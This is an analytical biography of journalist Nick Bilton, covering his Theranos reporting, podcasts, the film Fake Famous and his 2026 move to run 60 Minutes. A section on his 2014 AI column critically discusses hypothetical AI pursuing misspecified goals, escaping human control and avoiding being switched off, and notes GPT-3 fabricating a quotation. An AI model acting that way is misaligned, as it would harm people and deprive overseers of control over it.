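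Grueskin could make a better case from how Bilton has presented himself since. In 2021, Bilton wrote in his profile on Clubhouse, an audio chat app, that his Theranos articles were the basis for *The Inventor*, HBO's documentary about the company. He did not mention Carreyrou. Someone who first learned of the story from that sentence could easily think Bilton broke it, although a short biography has no room for acknowledgements, and a film can be based on a magazine article that itself follows a newspaper's reporting.

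### The Twitter investors' subpoena

Another article from 2016 drew Bilton into a lawsuit. That June, Vanity Fair published his "Twitter Is Betting Everything on Jack Dorsey. Will It Work?" Later that year, shareholders sued Twitter, claiming it had misled them in 2015 about how many people used the site each day and month. They eventually wanted Bilton to testify.

Some biographical accounts say that he fought this demand in 2016 and won on First Amendment grounds. The date is almost certainly wrong. Shearman & Sterling's *Northern District Of California Certifies Class In Securities Stock Drop Suit* records that Judge Jon Tigar let the shareholders sue as a group on 17 July 2018. Frankel (2020), in *Twitter wanted to redact key data in a summary judgment opinion*, reported for Reuters that Tigar refused in April 2020 to decide the case without a trial. In September 2021, shortly before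 the trial was due, Reuters reported that the investors wanted Bilton as a witness. Later that month Twitter agreed to settle for $809.5 million, so the case never went to trial and Bilton did not have to testify there. It is unclear whether a judge had ruled in his favour or the settlement ended the dispute.

### Inside the Hive

Bilton began hosting the podcast *Inside the Hive* in 2017. Vanity Fair made it with DGital Media, the company behind *Pod Save America*. The first episode was due on 19 May, with Bob Iger, then head of Disney, as the guest. Radio Ink's *Vanity Fair Podcast A Hive Of Activity* (2017) listed other guests for the first season, including the comedian Conan O'Brien, the conservative author Ann Coulter, Hillary Clinton's campaign manager Robby Mook, and Twitter's former chief executive Dick Costolo.

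Vanity Fair advertised the show as a weekly interview with "the leading minds in tech, politics, and culture" about what motivated them and what kept them up at night. It promised to bring listeners "into the room" where important decisions were made. An interview show needs access, and this one depended on powerful people wanting to appear. Bilton had told Politico that access was ruining technology journalism, though a long conversation gives a host more chance to press someone than 45 seconds does. The podcast received a nomination in a category for technology podcasts at the 2020 Webby Awards, which honour work on the internet.

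By early 2021 Bilton had stopped hosting the podcast. Emily Jane Fox and Joe Hagan took over, and Bilton returned that year to interview Brad Stone about a book on Amazon and to explain cryptocurrencies to Hagan, according to Vanity Fair's episode notes. Brian Stelter, formerly of CNN, hosted the show later. In late 2024 Bilton was a guest again, discussing Elon Musk's alliance with Donald Trump. Vanity Fair's listing on Apple's podcast service shows 409 episodes from 2017 to 2024.

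### The 2014 column on artificial intelligence

Bilton was already writing about the dangers of artificial intelligence at the Times. He set out his concerns most fully in a November 2014 Disruptions column, "Artificial Intelligence as a Threat", which the Taipei Times reprinted. The column begins by comparing AI with Ebola, bird flu and SARS. He writes that people can stop those diseases with enough resources, but that AI could soon become "unstoppable".

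Bilton starts with small failures, such as a rogue computer that briefly derails the stock market and causes billions in damage, or a driverless car that freezes on the highway after a bad software update. Both were plausible in 2014, and automated trading had already helped to cause a sudden crash in American shares in May 2010. He then says that the upheavals "can escalate quickly" and become cataclysmic. He doesn't explain how, and a car that stops working doesn't gradually turn into a machine that kills people on purpose.

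Bilton's example of a catastrophe is a medical robot, built to rid the world of cancer, that decides to exterminate everyone with a genetic tendency to the disease. The robot is working properly, but its instructions name a result without ruling out terrible ways of reaching it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses the same problem in *Superintelligence* (2014), where a machine told to make people smile might paralyse their faces into grins. Bilton's example has a real argument behind it, but to complete it he would have to explain how a hospital machine gets the power to kill millions of people and why nobody switches it off first.

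Bilton's column quotes Bostrom on tiny self-copying robots with which a "person of malicious intent" might wipe out intelligent life. Bostrom wrote that in a 2002 paper as an example of someone deliberately misusing nanotechnology, which has little to do with machines escaping control.

Bilton anticipates the objection that programmers will build in safeguards, and answers that they took nearly half a century to stop computers from crashing when people checked their email. It's a good joke and a fair reason for suspicion, but weak proof. A crashed email program rarely hurt anyone and companies had little reason to spend heavily on preventing it, whereas engineers do much better with the software that flies airliners.

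Bilton then cites Musk, who had called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes", and Stephen Hawking, who had written that success in creating it would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. Bilton ends the Hawking quotation too early, leaving out "unless we learn how to avoid the risks", words that make the original sentence a case for research rather than a prophecy. Hawking's co-authors included Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, and naming him would have helped Bilton's argument more than citing Musk did.

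Bilton then identifies two main problems. The more immediate one is that machines are beginning to make decisions like people but "don't have morality and likely never will". He gives no argument for the prediction. The more distant problem is superintelligence. Once machines are as intelligent as people, they can build smarter machines, which build still smarter ones, and people lose control of the progress. "We can't build safeguards into something that we haven't built ourselves," he writes.

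This is the best argument in the column, though it proves less than he thinks. People would still build the first machine in the series. If they gave it aims that it would try to preserve, it would have a reason to pass them on to its successors, so they would have to build in the safeguards at the start. That may be extremely hard, but it isn't impossible by definition. The speed of improvement is also uncertain, since each improvement might be harder to find than the last.

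James Barrat, who wrote *Our Final Invention*, told Bilton that humans steer the future because they are the smartest beings on the planet, so anything smarter "will rule over us". Intelligence explains how a machine could rule but not why it would try. Bostrom's answer is that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without anyone turning you off. Without that step, the argument relies almost entirely on the comparison with humans.

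Bilton is more convincing on autonomous weapons. He spoke to Bonnie Docherty, who lectures on law at Harvard, researches weapons for Human Rights Watch and had written several reports on the subject. She told him that if one state builds machines that choose whom to kill, others will follow, as they did with nuclear bombs. Her argument assumes only that governments are rivals, so it holds even without superintelligence. She wanted treaties in place before such weapons reached the battlefield.

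Bilton proposes a surprisingly modest remedy. He concedes that some disasters will probably happen anyway, but suggests that others follow Google, which had bought the London AI company DeepMind that year and agreed to set up a safety and ethics board. DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis said in a video interview that everyone building AI should think about the ethics "way ahead of time". The board achieved very little. Google did not publicly name its members. In his 2023 biography of Musk, Walter Isaacson describes a safety council, apparently the same body, that met once, at Musk's company SpaceX. Musk attended and concluded that it was worthless. Even an active board could have governed only Google, while the column's worst cases involve rival armies and machines that no company controls.

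### Faked voices and automated writers

At Vanity Fair, Bilton turned from machines that escape control to people who misuse them. He had already discussed such misuse in April 2014, when he explained on WNYC, New York's public radio station, how governments and corporations used automated accounts to sway opinion. In January 2017 he wrote about software for faking audio and video. Boing Boing (2017) quoted his description of VoCo, an Adobe program that learned a voice from ten to twenty minutes of recordings and then spoke whatever the user typed. He also described Face2Face, which researchers used with an ordinary webcam to transfer one person's expressions onto someone else's face in existing video.

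On Radiolab's *Breaking News* (2019), Bilton recalled that a friend had mentioned VoCo to him. He then watched a demonstration that made the comedian Keegan-Michael Key say, in his own voice, that he had kissed his colleague Jordan Peele. Bilton imagined a fake conversation between Vladimir Putin and Trump's former campaign chairman Paul Manafort. He said that anyone who combined the two technologies would be "the ultimate puppeteer".

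This is a much tighter argument than the one in 2014. The tools existed, people already had motives to use them, and social media would spread the results within minutes. Its weak point is that Bilton judged VoCo by a demonstration its maker had staged. He wrote that the voice didn't sound "even remotely computer-generated", whereas Radiolab's reporter was careful to describe what was claimed in the demo. Ira Kemelmacher-Shlizerman, who worked on similar software at the University of Washington, thought people would become more sceptical once they knew fakes were possible. The reporter replied that a man had recently taken a gun to a Washington pizzeria because of a made-up story in print. Another problem with her answer is that people who distrust all recordings will also distrust the real ones.

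By about the start of June 2022, Bilton saw AI as a threat to his own job. In a Vanity Fair column that Columbia Engineering reposted, he wrote that people had expected AI to replace bus drivers and garbage collectors first, but that writers, illustrators and photographers now looked more exposed. He gave Sudowrite, a writing tool built on OpenAI's language model GPT-3, one sentence about a loud clicking noise, and it wrote the rest of the paragraph. When he asked for more description, it suggested adding smells. He was also impressed by Dall-E, OpenAI's image generator, which could draw an astronaut on a horse in almost any style.

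Halfway through, Bilton quotes Hod Lipson, a robotics researcher at Columbia, as saying that computers don't think like artists and only produce output based on what they have seen. He then admits that he never interviewed Lipson and that ShortlyAI, another GPT-3 program, supplied the quotation. When Bilton checked it with him, Lipson called it accurate but offered a better version: like a human, the computer produces output based on what it has experienced. Lipson was pointing to a similarity between people and computers, whereas Bilton had just told readers that computers can "simply copy" what people have made.

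The trick works well on the page, but Bilton misunderstood how it was done. He says the program found Lipson's work, read his papers and interviews, and picked the most compelling quotation. In fact, GPT-3 produced likely text from patterns in its training data rather than looking things up. It could make up a quotation as fluently as it repeated one, so Bilton was right to call Lipson, though he mistook the reason the call was necessary.

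Amit Gupta, a co-founder of Sudowrite, told Bilton that AI would take over routine financial and sports reports first and that people would write most other journalism with its help. Bilton was gloomier, expecting many people to lose their jobs and readers to be unable to tell who or what had written an article. He also worried about fake images in politics, and doubted that the companies would discover the dangers before releasing their products, which he said had "never happened before in technological history". In 2014 he had cited Google's ethics board as an example to follow. ChatGPT came out about six months after the column. His sense of how fast the field was moving has held up better than his explanation of the technology.

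### The Nick, Dick and Paul Show

In January 2026 Bilton started another weekly podcast, with Costolo and the investor Paul Kedrosky. In its description of *The Nick, Dick and Paul Show* (2026), iHeartPodcasts promises insider access and says the hosts will explain "how the world might end (and how we might still save it)". Costolo, who had been a figure in *Hatching Twitter* and then a guest on *Inside the Hive*, brought that access as a co-host.

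When Bilton got the CBS job, The Daily Beast's *New '60 Minutes' Producer's Cringe Side Hustle Revealed* found that the show's most popular episode on YouTube, about the Davos conference, had only 714 views. That count excludes people who listened through podcast apps, probably the larger group for a show of this kind.

The hosts often discuss AI, along with interest rates, Hollywood and the wellness industry. An April episode, "When AI Kills", covered chatbots' influence on individual users, including in cases of murder. According to its description, the hosts chose these "micro" dangers over the "macro" ones. In 2014 Bilton had been most afraid of machines that might one day rule everyone. An episode on Musk's dispute with OpenAI followed in May, and one on whether AI is conscious in June, a week after Bilton took over *60 Minutes*.

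## Fake Famous, other screen work and the move to 60 Minutes

Bilton had directed his first film by the time he stopped hosting *Inside the Hive* in early 2021. *Fake Famous*, which he also wrote, narrated and produced, aired on HBO on 2 February 2021. HBO promoted it as "an innovative social experiment", as quoted in *Watch people fake their way to influencerdom in the trailer* (Waite, 2021). Influencers are people whom companies reward for promoting products to a large online following. Bilton wanted to see whether he could turn people with about a thousand Instagram followers into influencers by buying them more followers.

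### How Bilton made people look famous

The casting call read "Do you want to be famous?" Bilton told Watkins (2021), in *HBO doc shows how it's easy to make "Fake Famous" influencers*, that 5,000 people replied, while The Zoe Report's *HBO's Documentary Fake Famous Unpacks The Reality Of Influencer Culture* gives 4,000. His team narrowed them to 250 and planned to choose two, but chose three because they liked them all too much to drop one. The team passed over musicians, who might have become famous for their talent.

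All three were young, had moved to Los Angeles and had jobs they didn't much want. Dominique Druckman was an aspiring actor who worked for a sportswear shop. Chris Bailey, a fashion designer from Arizona, also worked in retail, and Wylie Heiner, from Atlanta, assisted an estate agent in Beverly Hills.

Bilton bought followers, mostly bots, for all three. An account with many followers and hardly any likes looks suspicious, so he also bought likes and comments, and kept buying them as new photos went up. Jenn's Trends (2021), an Instagram consultant's blog, found only one price in the film, $116.90 for 7,500 followers from a service called Famoid. That is about 1.6 cents each, so 250,000 would cost roughly $3,900, not counting likes, comments and photographers. Bilton never gives the total, which is a pity in a film about how easily people can buy the look of fame.

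The luxury was mostly improvised. Druckman laid her head in a child's paddling pool to suggest a resort, and tagged a photo taken in a back garden as a fancy hotel. A toilet seat served as the window of a private plane. Berman (2021) writes in her Time review, *What HBO's Fake Famous Doesn't Understand About Young People and Influencer Culture*, that people who want a more convincing set can rent a room in Los Angeles fitted out as a jet cabin for $50 an hour.

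Two of the three dropped out. Bailey deleted the bots and decided to build a following honestly. Heiner felt guilty when friends asked about his new followers, and he withdrew from Instagram after a nasty exchange with one follower. He lost interest in online attention once he found a better job. Druckman stayed and went from about 1,100 followers to more than 250,000. Companies sent her jewellery and gadgets and invited her on trips, and she started doing better at auditions. But the free products brought her no income, and she still slept on a mattress on the floor.

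Bilton concludes that influencer fame is largely a fraud, that brands reward people for audiences that don't exist, and that the platforms tolerate it because they profit from it. He also thinks it harms viewers. He told Watkins that while monitoring the accounts he caught himself envying lives he knew might be staged, and decided that "the whole point of influencing is to make you feel bad." In Twitter's early days he had gone around the Times newsroom urging colleagues to sign up.

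### What the experiment can prove

Bilton's test of a tool that is supposed to detect fake followers holds up well. He ran Druckman's account through it, and it counted almost 100,000 followers as real and engaged, though he had bought all but about 1,200 of them. Because he knew how many he had bought, this one failure is enough to show that such a tool can be badly wrong. Falls, a marketing strategist selling a book on influencers, describes the test in a critical article, *HBO's 'Fake Famous' Documentary Gets Influencer Marketing All Wrong*. An agency executive told him that such tools are only a first check and that careful brands look for sudden jumps in followers, but the companies that sent Druckman products had evidently not been that careful.

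The consultant at Jenn's Trends wrote, however, that companies offered free products even to her daughter, whose account had fewer than 200 followers. It is hard to say how much the bots added without knowing what Druckman would have received with her original 1,100 followers.

It is even harder to say why Druckman succeeded, because Bilton changed several things at once. She got followers, likes, professional photographs and a director who planned her posts and needed someone in his film to become famous. A better test would have given one person only the photographs and another only the bots. Bailey's attempt to become famous honestly is the closest comparison, but he and Druckman differed in too many other ways for it to be very useful.

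Druckman's own ability is the obvious rival explanation. During the pandemic she made a funny advertisement for a bidet, which went viral and brought her real followers. Bilton attributed this to people stuck at home assuming she was famous. Stephanie McNeal, in BuzzFeed News' *"Fake Famous" Doesn't Understand Influencers At All, But Mocks Them Anyway*, thought Druckman was simply good at it. Berman asked whether looks and gender had helped, and whether the account won Druckman acting work because it showed she could act. All of these could be true, and viewers can't tell from the film how much each one mattered.

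Bilton goes furthest beyond his evidence when he says of fakery among influencers in general, "Almost everyone does this in one form or another." The three people he recruited can't show how common it is among other influencers. When Falls looked for better data, the head of Tagger, a company with its own tool for detecting fakes, told him that 57 per cent of influencer accounts had bought followers or engagement. That would be alarming, but it isn't almost everyone. Another company, Julius, rated the audiences of 100 popular American influencers and gave about eight in ten a good score. Both findings could be right, since someone who once bought ten followers counts as a buyer but still has a mostly real audience.

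Some of Bilton's numbers can't be right. He told Watkins that 140 million people on Instagram had more than 100,000 followers and that 40 million had more than a million. Forty million accounts with a million followers each would need 40 trillion follows. Instagram limits each account to following 7,500 others, so this would take over five billion accounts, all following the maximum, when the service had one or two billion users. Bilton thought the figures showed that most of this fame was fake, but they were more likely wrong. His claim that 87 per cent of American children want to be influencers above any other job is also doubtful. It may be a garbled version of a 2019 Morning Consult survey in which 86 per cent of Americans aged 13 to 38 said they would post sponsored content for money, which is a much weaker ambition.

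The evidence partly supports the claim about the platforms. Buying followers breaks Instagram's rules, yet Druckman's account still had 348,712 followers when Falls checked it around the time of the broadcast, so Instagram had failed to clean up at least one heavily faked account. An experiment on Instagram's users can't show whether the company leaves such accounts alone for the money.

### Reviews and replies

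McNeal's review was the angriest. She objected that Bilton mocked an industry built mainly by women, and that he illustrated it with footage of people who had real businesses, including Kayla Itsines, who built a fitness company. Two of the influencers shown told her that nobody had asked their permission. One was Mimi Goodwin, a sewing teacher, whose spokesperson called the use of her photo "potentially defamatory". Bilton and his producer, Annabelle Dunne, replied through a spokesperson that the film used publicly available material. That may answer the legal question, but it doesn't explain why they included Goodwin in a montage about fakes.

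Berman mainly complained that Bilton ignored money. The participants had dull, badly paid jobs, and Druckman says near the end that she would be an influencer full time if it paid enough. This makes wanting to be an influencer seem less like vanity and more like wanting a better job. The Daily Beast's *Fake Famous Is HBO's Lame Attempt at Mocking Influencer Culture* also found that the film missed why people seek this kind of fame and why others watch them. Naomi Fry reviewed the film for The New Yorker under the headline "'Fake Famous' and the Tedium of Influencer Culture".

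These critics were in the minority, at least by the count on Apple TV's page for *Fake Famous* (2021), which lists a Rotten Tomatoes score of 73 per cent, with 11 of 15 reviews positive. Bilton took the criticism calmly, telling Falls that it kept the conversation going. When Falls asked why the film left out the industry's standards against buying followers, Bilton answered that there had been "literally zero best practices". Falls disagreed, since speakers at marketing conferences had been warning against the practice for more than a decade. In his interview with Watkins, Bilton conceded that perhaps 5 per cent of influencer culture was good, such as people who teach others to cook, but there is little sign of that exception in the film.

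### Other films and series

Bilton was a producer or writer on most of his other screen work. He was a producer on *The Inventor* (2019), Alex Gibney's HBO documentary about Theranos, which Bilton had covered for Vanity Fair. For Netflix, he was a producer or executive producer of *Unknown: Killer Robots* (2023), about military AI, *Ashley Madison: Sex, Lies & Scandal* (2024) and *Biggest Heist Ever* (2024). *Biggest Heist Ever* is about Heather Morgan and Ilya Lichtenstein and the theft of a fortune in bitcoin. According to Bilton's Silicon Flatirons biography, the project began with his Vanity Fair story "Bitcoin Bonnie and Clyde".

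He was also a staff writer on *The Idol* (2023), an HBO drama about a pop star that The Guardian ranked among the worst shows ever made. Staff writer is normally the most junior job in a writers' room, so he bears little responsibility for the result. His largest project is a crime film set in Hawaii, announced in February 2025 with Martin Scorsese as director and Dwayne Johnson, Leonardo DiCaprio and Emily Blunt in the cast. Bilton is its writer and one of its producers. This is apparently the same project that Tani (2026) mentioned in *The 'completely new' '60 Minutes'*, which described a planned Scorsese film of *The Company*, a forthcoming book by Bilton and Johnson.

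### Why Bari Weiss chose him

None of this work was in television news. In 2011 Bilton had reportedly turned down a CBS job that included regular on-air appearances, and by 2026 he considered himself out of journalism. Then Bari Weiss, the editor-in-chief of CBS News, approached him. Weiss, who also had no background in television, had founded The Free Press, a news and opinion site. David Ellison, the new head of CBS's parent company Paramount, had appointed her to run CBS News in October 2025.

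On 28 May 2026 Weiss replaced Tanya Simon with Bilton. Simon had worked at *60 Minutes* for three decades and had run it for about a year. *Bari Weiss replaces 30-year '60 Minutes' veteran with outsider Nick Bilton* (Noveck, 2026) quotes a memo in which Weiss and CBS News president Tom Cibrowski said they wanted the programme to reach beyond its one-hour broadcast, play a larger part in the rest of CBS News and meet its own best standards of fairness and fearlessness. They thought Bilton had the energy of the show's founders. In CBS News' *Nick Bilton named executive producer of "60 Minutes"*, Weiss called him one of the most entrepreneurial journalists of the time.

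Bilton made a similar case in his first memo to the staff, which TheWrap, an entertainment trade site, printed in full. He had spent his career writing about industries that new technology destroyed, and he thought the few survivors had seen the change coming and adapted. *60 Minutes* still produced one hour a week for people who now watched and read at all hours. He had "a notebook full of ideas" but would meet everyone before presenting a plan in about thirty days. He told Tani that he wanted more investigations and more of the correspondents' work online. He wasn't worried about his lack of broadcast experience, because Don Hewitt had founded the show to make short documentaries and plenty of people there already knew how to get it on air.

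Critics doubted the diagnosis. "An Ice Cube That Is Melting" (2026), in the *Columbia Journalism Review*, pointed out that *60 Minutes* was the country's most popular news programme, with more than nine million viewers a week, and that its audience had grown 9 per cent in the latest season. Steve Kroft, a former correspondent, said nobody had given a reason for the dismissals. Tani granted that traditional television was losing viewers fast and that programmes had to stand out online. But he also saw a general disregard for television experience at Weiss's CBS, and blamed it for practical failures such as a bungled visa application that kept a news anchor out of China.

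Growth in one season doesn't disprove a long decline, so Bilton had a reasonable case for doing more online. The decline is a much weaker reason to dismiss experienced reporters, since he would need their work to publish online. Weiss parted with two correspondents, Sharyn Alfonsi and Cecilia Vega, on the day she appointed him, and Anderson Cooper had already left.

Many critics suspected a political reason. President Trump had sued over a *60 Minutes* interview with Kamala Harris, and Paramount paid $16 million to settle in July 2025, shortly before regulators approved its merger with Ellison's company Skydance. That December, Weiss held back Alfonsi's report on migrants whom the administration had deported to a prison in El Salvador. Weiss wanted more effort to interview officials, while Alfonsi thought the decision was political. The report ran a month later with extra comments from the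 administration, but without the on-camera interview Weiss had wanted. Bilton is an odd choice for anyone trying to please Trump, because he had criticized Trump's first administration in Vanity Fair. When he took the job, he said the programme would remain "fearless in the face of any external pressure or influence".

### The clash with Scott Pelley

Bilton met the staff in early June. Scott Pelley, one of the programme's best-known correspondents, questioned him in front of them, called his qualifications "slender" and said the firings were "murdering *60 Minutes*". Pelley also asked what had been wrong with Alfonsi. Charles Forelle, Weiss's managing editor, called Pelley rude and told him the meeting was not an interview. Bilton fired Pelley the next day.

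Few managers would keep an employee who publicly accused them of destroying the place, and Pelley did much more than ask for information. But it was fair to ask about Alfonsi's departure, and Bilton had just promised in writing to hear from the staff what wasn't working. Dismissing Pelley also gave his colleagues a reason to keep quiet. The three remaining correspondents, Lesley Stahl, Bill Whitaker and Jon Wertheim, said they would stay and fight for the programme, but that newsrooms "are not supposed to be run like dictatorships".

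On 4 June Bilton sent a more conciliatory memo, promising that the programme would be independent and telling the staff that he shared their values. He met the correspondents and promoted Maria Gavrilovic, who had long been Pelley's producer. This seems to have prevented a mass walkout. But Bilton could promise independence only on his own behalf. Pelley had accused Weiss, not Bilton, of favouring the administration, and Bilton works for Weiss. According to Poynter, a journalism institute, CBS denied that its executives had tried to put political bias into reports, but Weiss saw intervening in them as part of an editor-in-chief's job.

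A week after the meeting, Lee, Coster and Chmielewski (2026), in *Nick Bilton has hired consultant to help with transition to '60 Minutes'*, reported that Bilton had taken on an adviser to help with the broadcasting side. Dickey (2026), in *New '60 Minutes' Chief Nick Bilton Brought in TV Consultant*, identified her as Kelly Funke, a television production consultant. Hiring her was sensible, though somewhat at odds with his remark to Tani that the job was not "the slightest bit intimidating".

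Over the summer Bilton changed the programme's on-air team. Norah O'Donnell, who had worked for the programme before, and Ross Douthat, a conservative columnist at the Times, became full correspondents. The author Sebastian Junger and the reporters Gianna Toboni and Trevor Phillips joined as contributors. Bilton argued that the newcomers knew how to reach modern audiences and that Douthat could make difficult subjects approachable. Critics saw another move to the right and wondered whether an opinion writer could report neutrally. Douthat had some interviewing experience from hosting a Times podcast, whose guests included Vice President JD Vance.

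### The ratings

The new season's first episode, on 13 September 2026, drew 7.7 million viewers, 19 per cent fewer than the previous year's premiere. The audience aged 25 to 54, which advertisers value most, fell by a third to 1.5 million. Raw Story's *Bari Weiss smacked with 'pretty striking drop' as early returns come in* (2026) called the episode's audience the smallest for a premiere in records going back to at least 2000.

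The figures in *Refurbished '60 Minutes' Debuts to a 19% Ratings Drop* (Seitz and Katz, 2026) were preliminary and came from a panel of households whose viewing is tracked by Nielsen, the ratings company. A year earlier, Nielsen had started combining the panel with data from set-top boxes and smart televisions, which tends to produce higher totals, so panel figures shouldn't be compared with combined ones. The change could also explain some of the 9 per cent growth that critics credited to Simon's last season.

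By December the decline in ratings was clearer. Ornedo (2026), in *'60 Minutes' Heads for Ratings Rock Bottom Under Bari Weiss*, summarized an analysis of Nielsen data that The Guardian published on 2 December. The season's first ten episodes averaged just over 8 million viewers, down about 15 per cent from about 9.5 million for the same stretch a year before. The audience aged 25 to 54 fell by 23 per cent. The programme was on course for its smallest audience ever for a season.

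The averages don't show why viewers left. They may have left because of Pelley's dismissal, the months of bad publicity, the new correspondents or the general drift away from broadcast television. The averages also don't measure the online audience that Bilton said he wanted. He told The Wall Street Journal that he could control the quality and mix of the stories, and that the audience would come if the journalism was good. Weiss said she could never build anything if she worried about how many people watched a particular segment.

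Guy Campanile, a former managing editor whom CBS fired in the May overhaul, objected to this. If ratings don't matter, he asked, why did they fire everybody? He also complained that the programme had the same form as the one he had helped to run, and asked what had happened to the notebook full of ideas. He has an obvious grievance, but the question is fair to ask of a producer who said the show had to evolve or die. Campanile also warned that attracting viewers usually gets harder once the football season ends. The episode of 22 November, which followed a game, had drawn 9.7 million.
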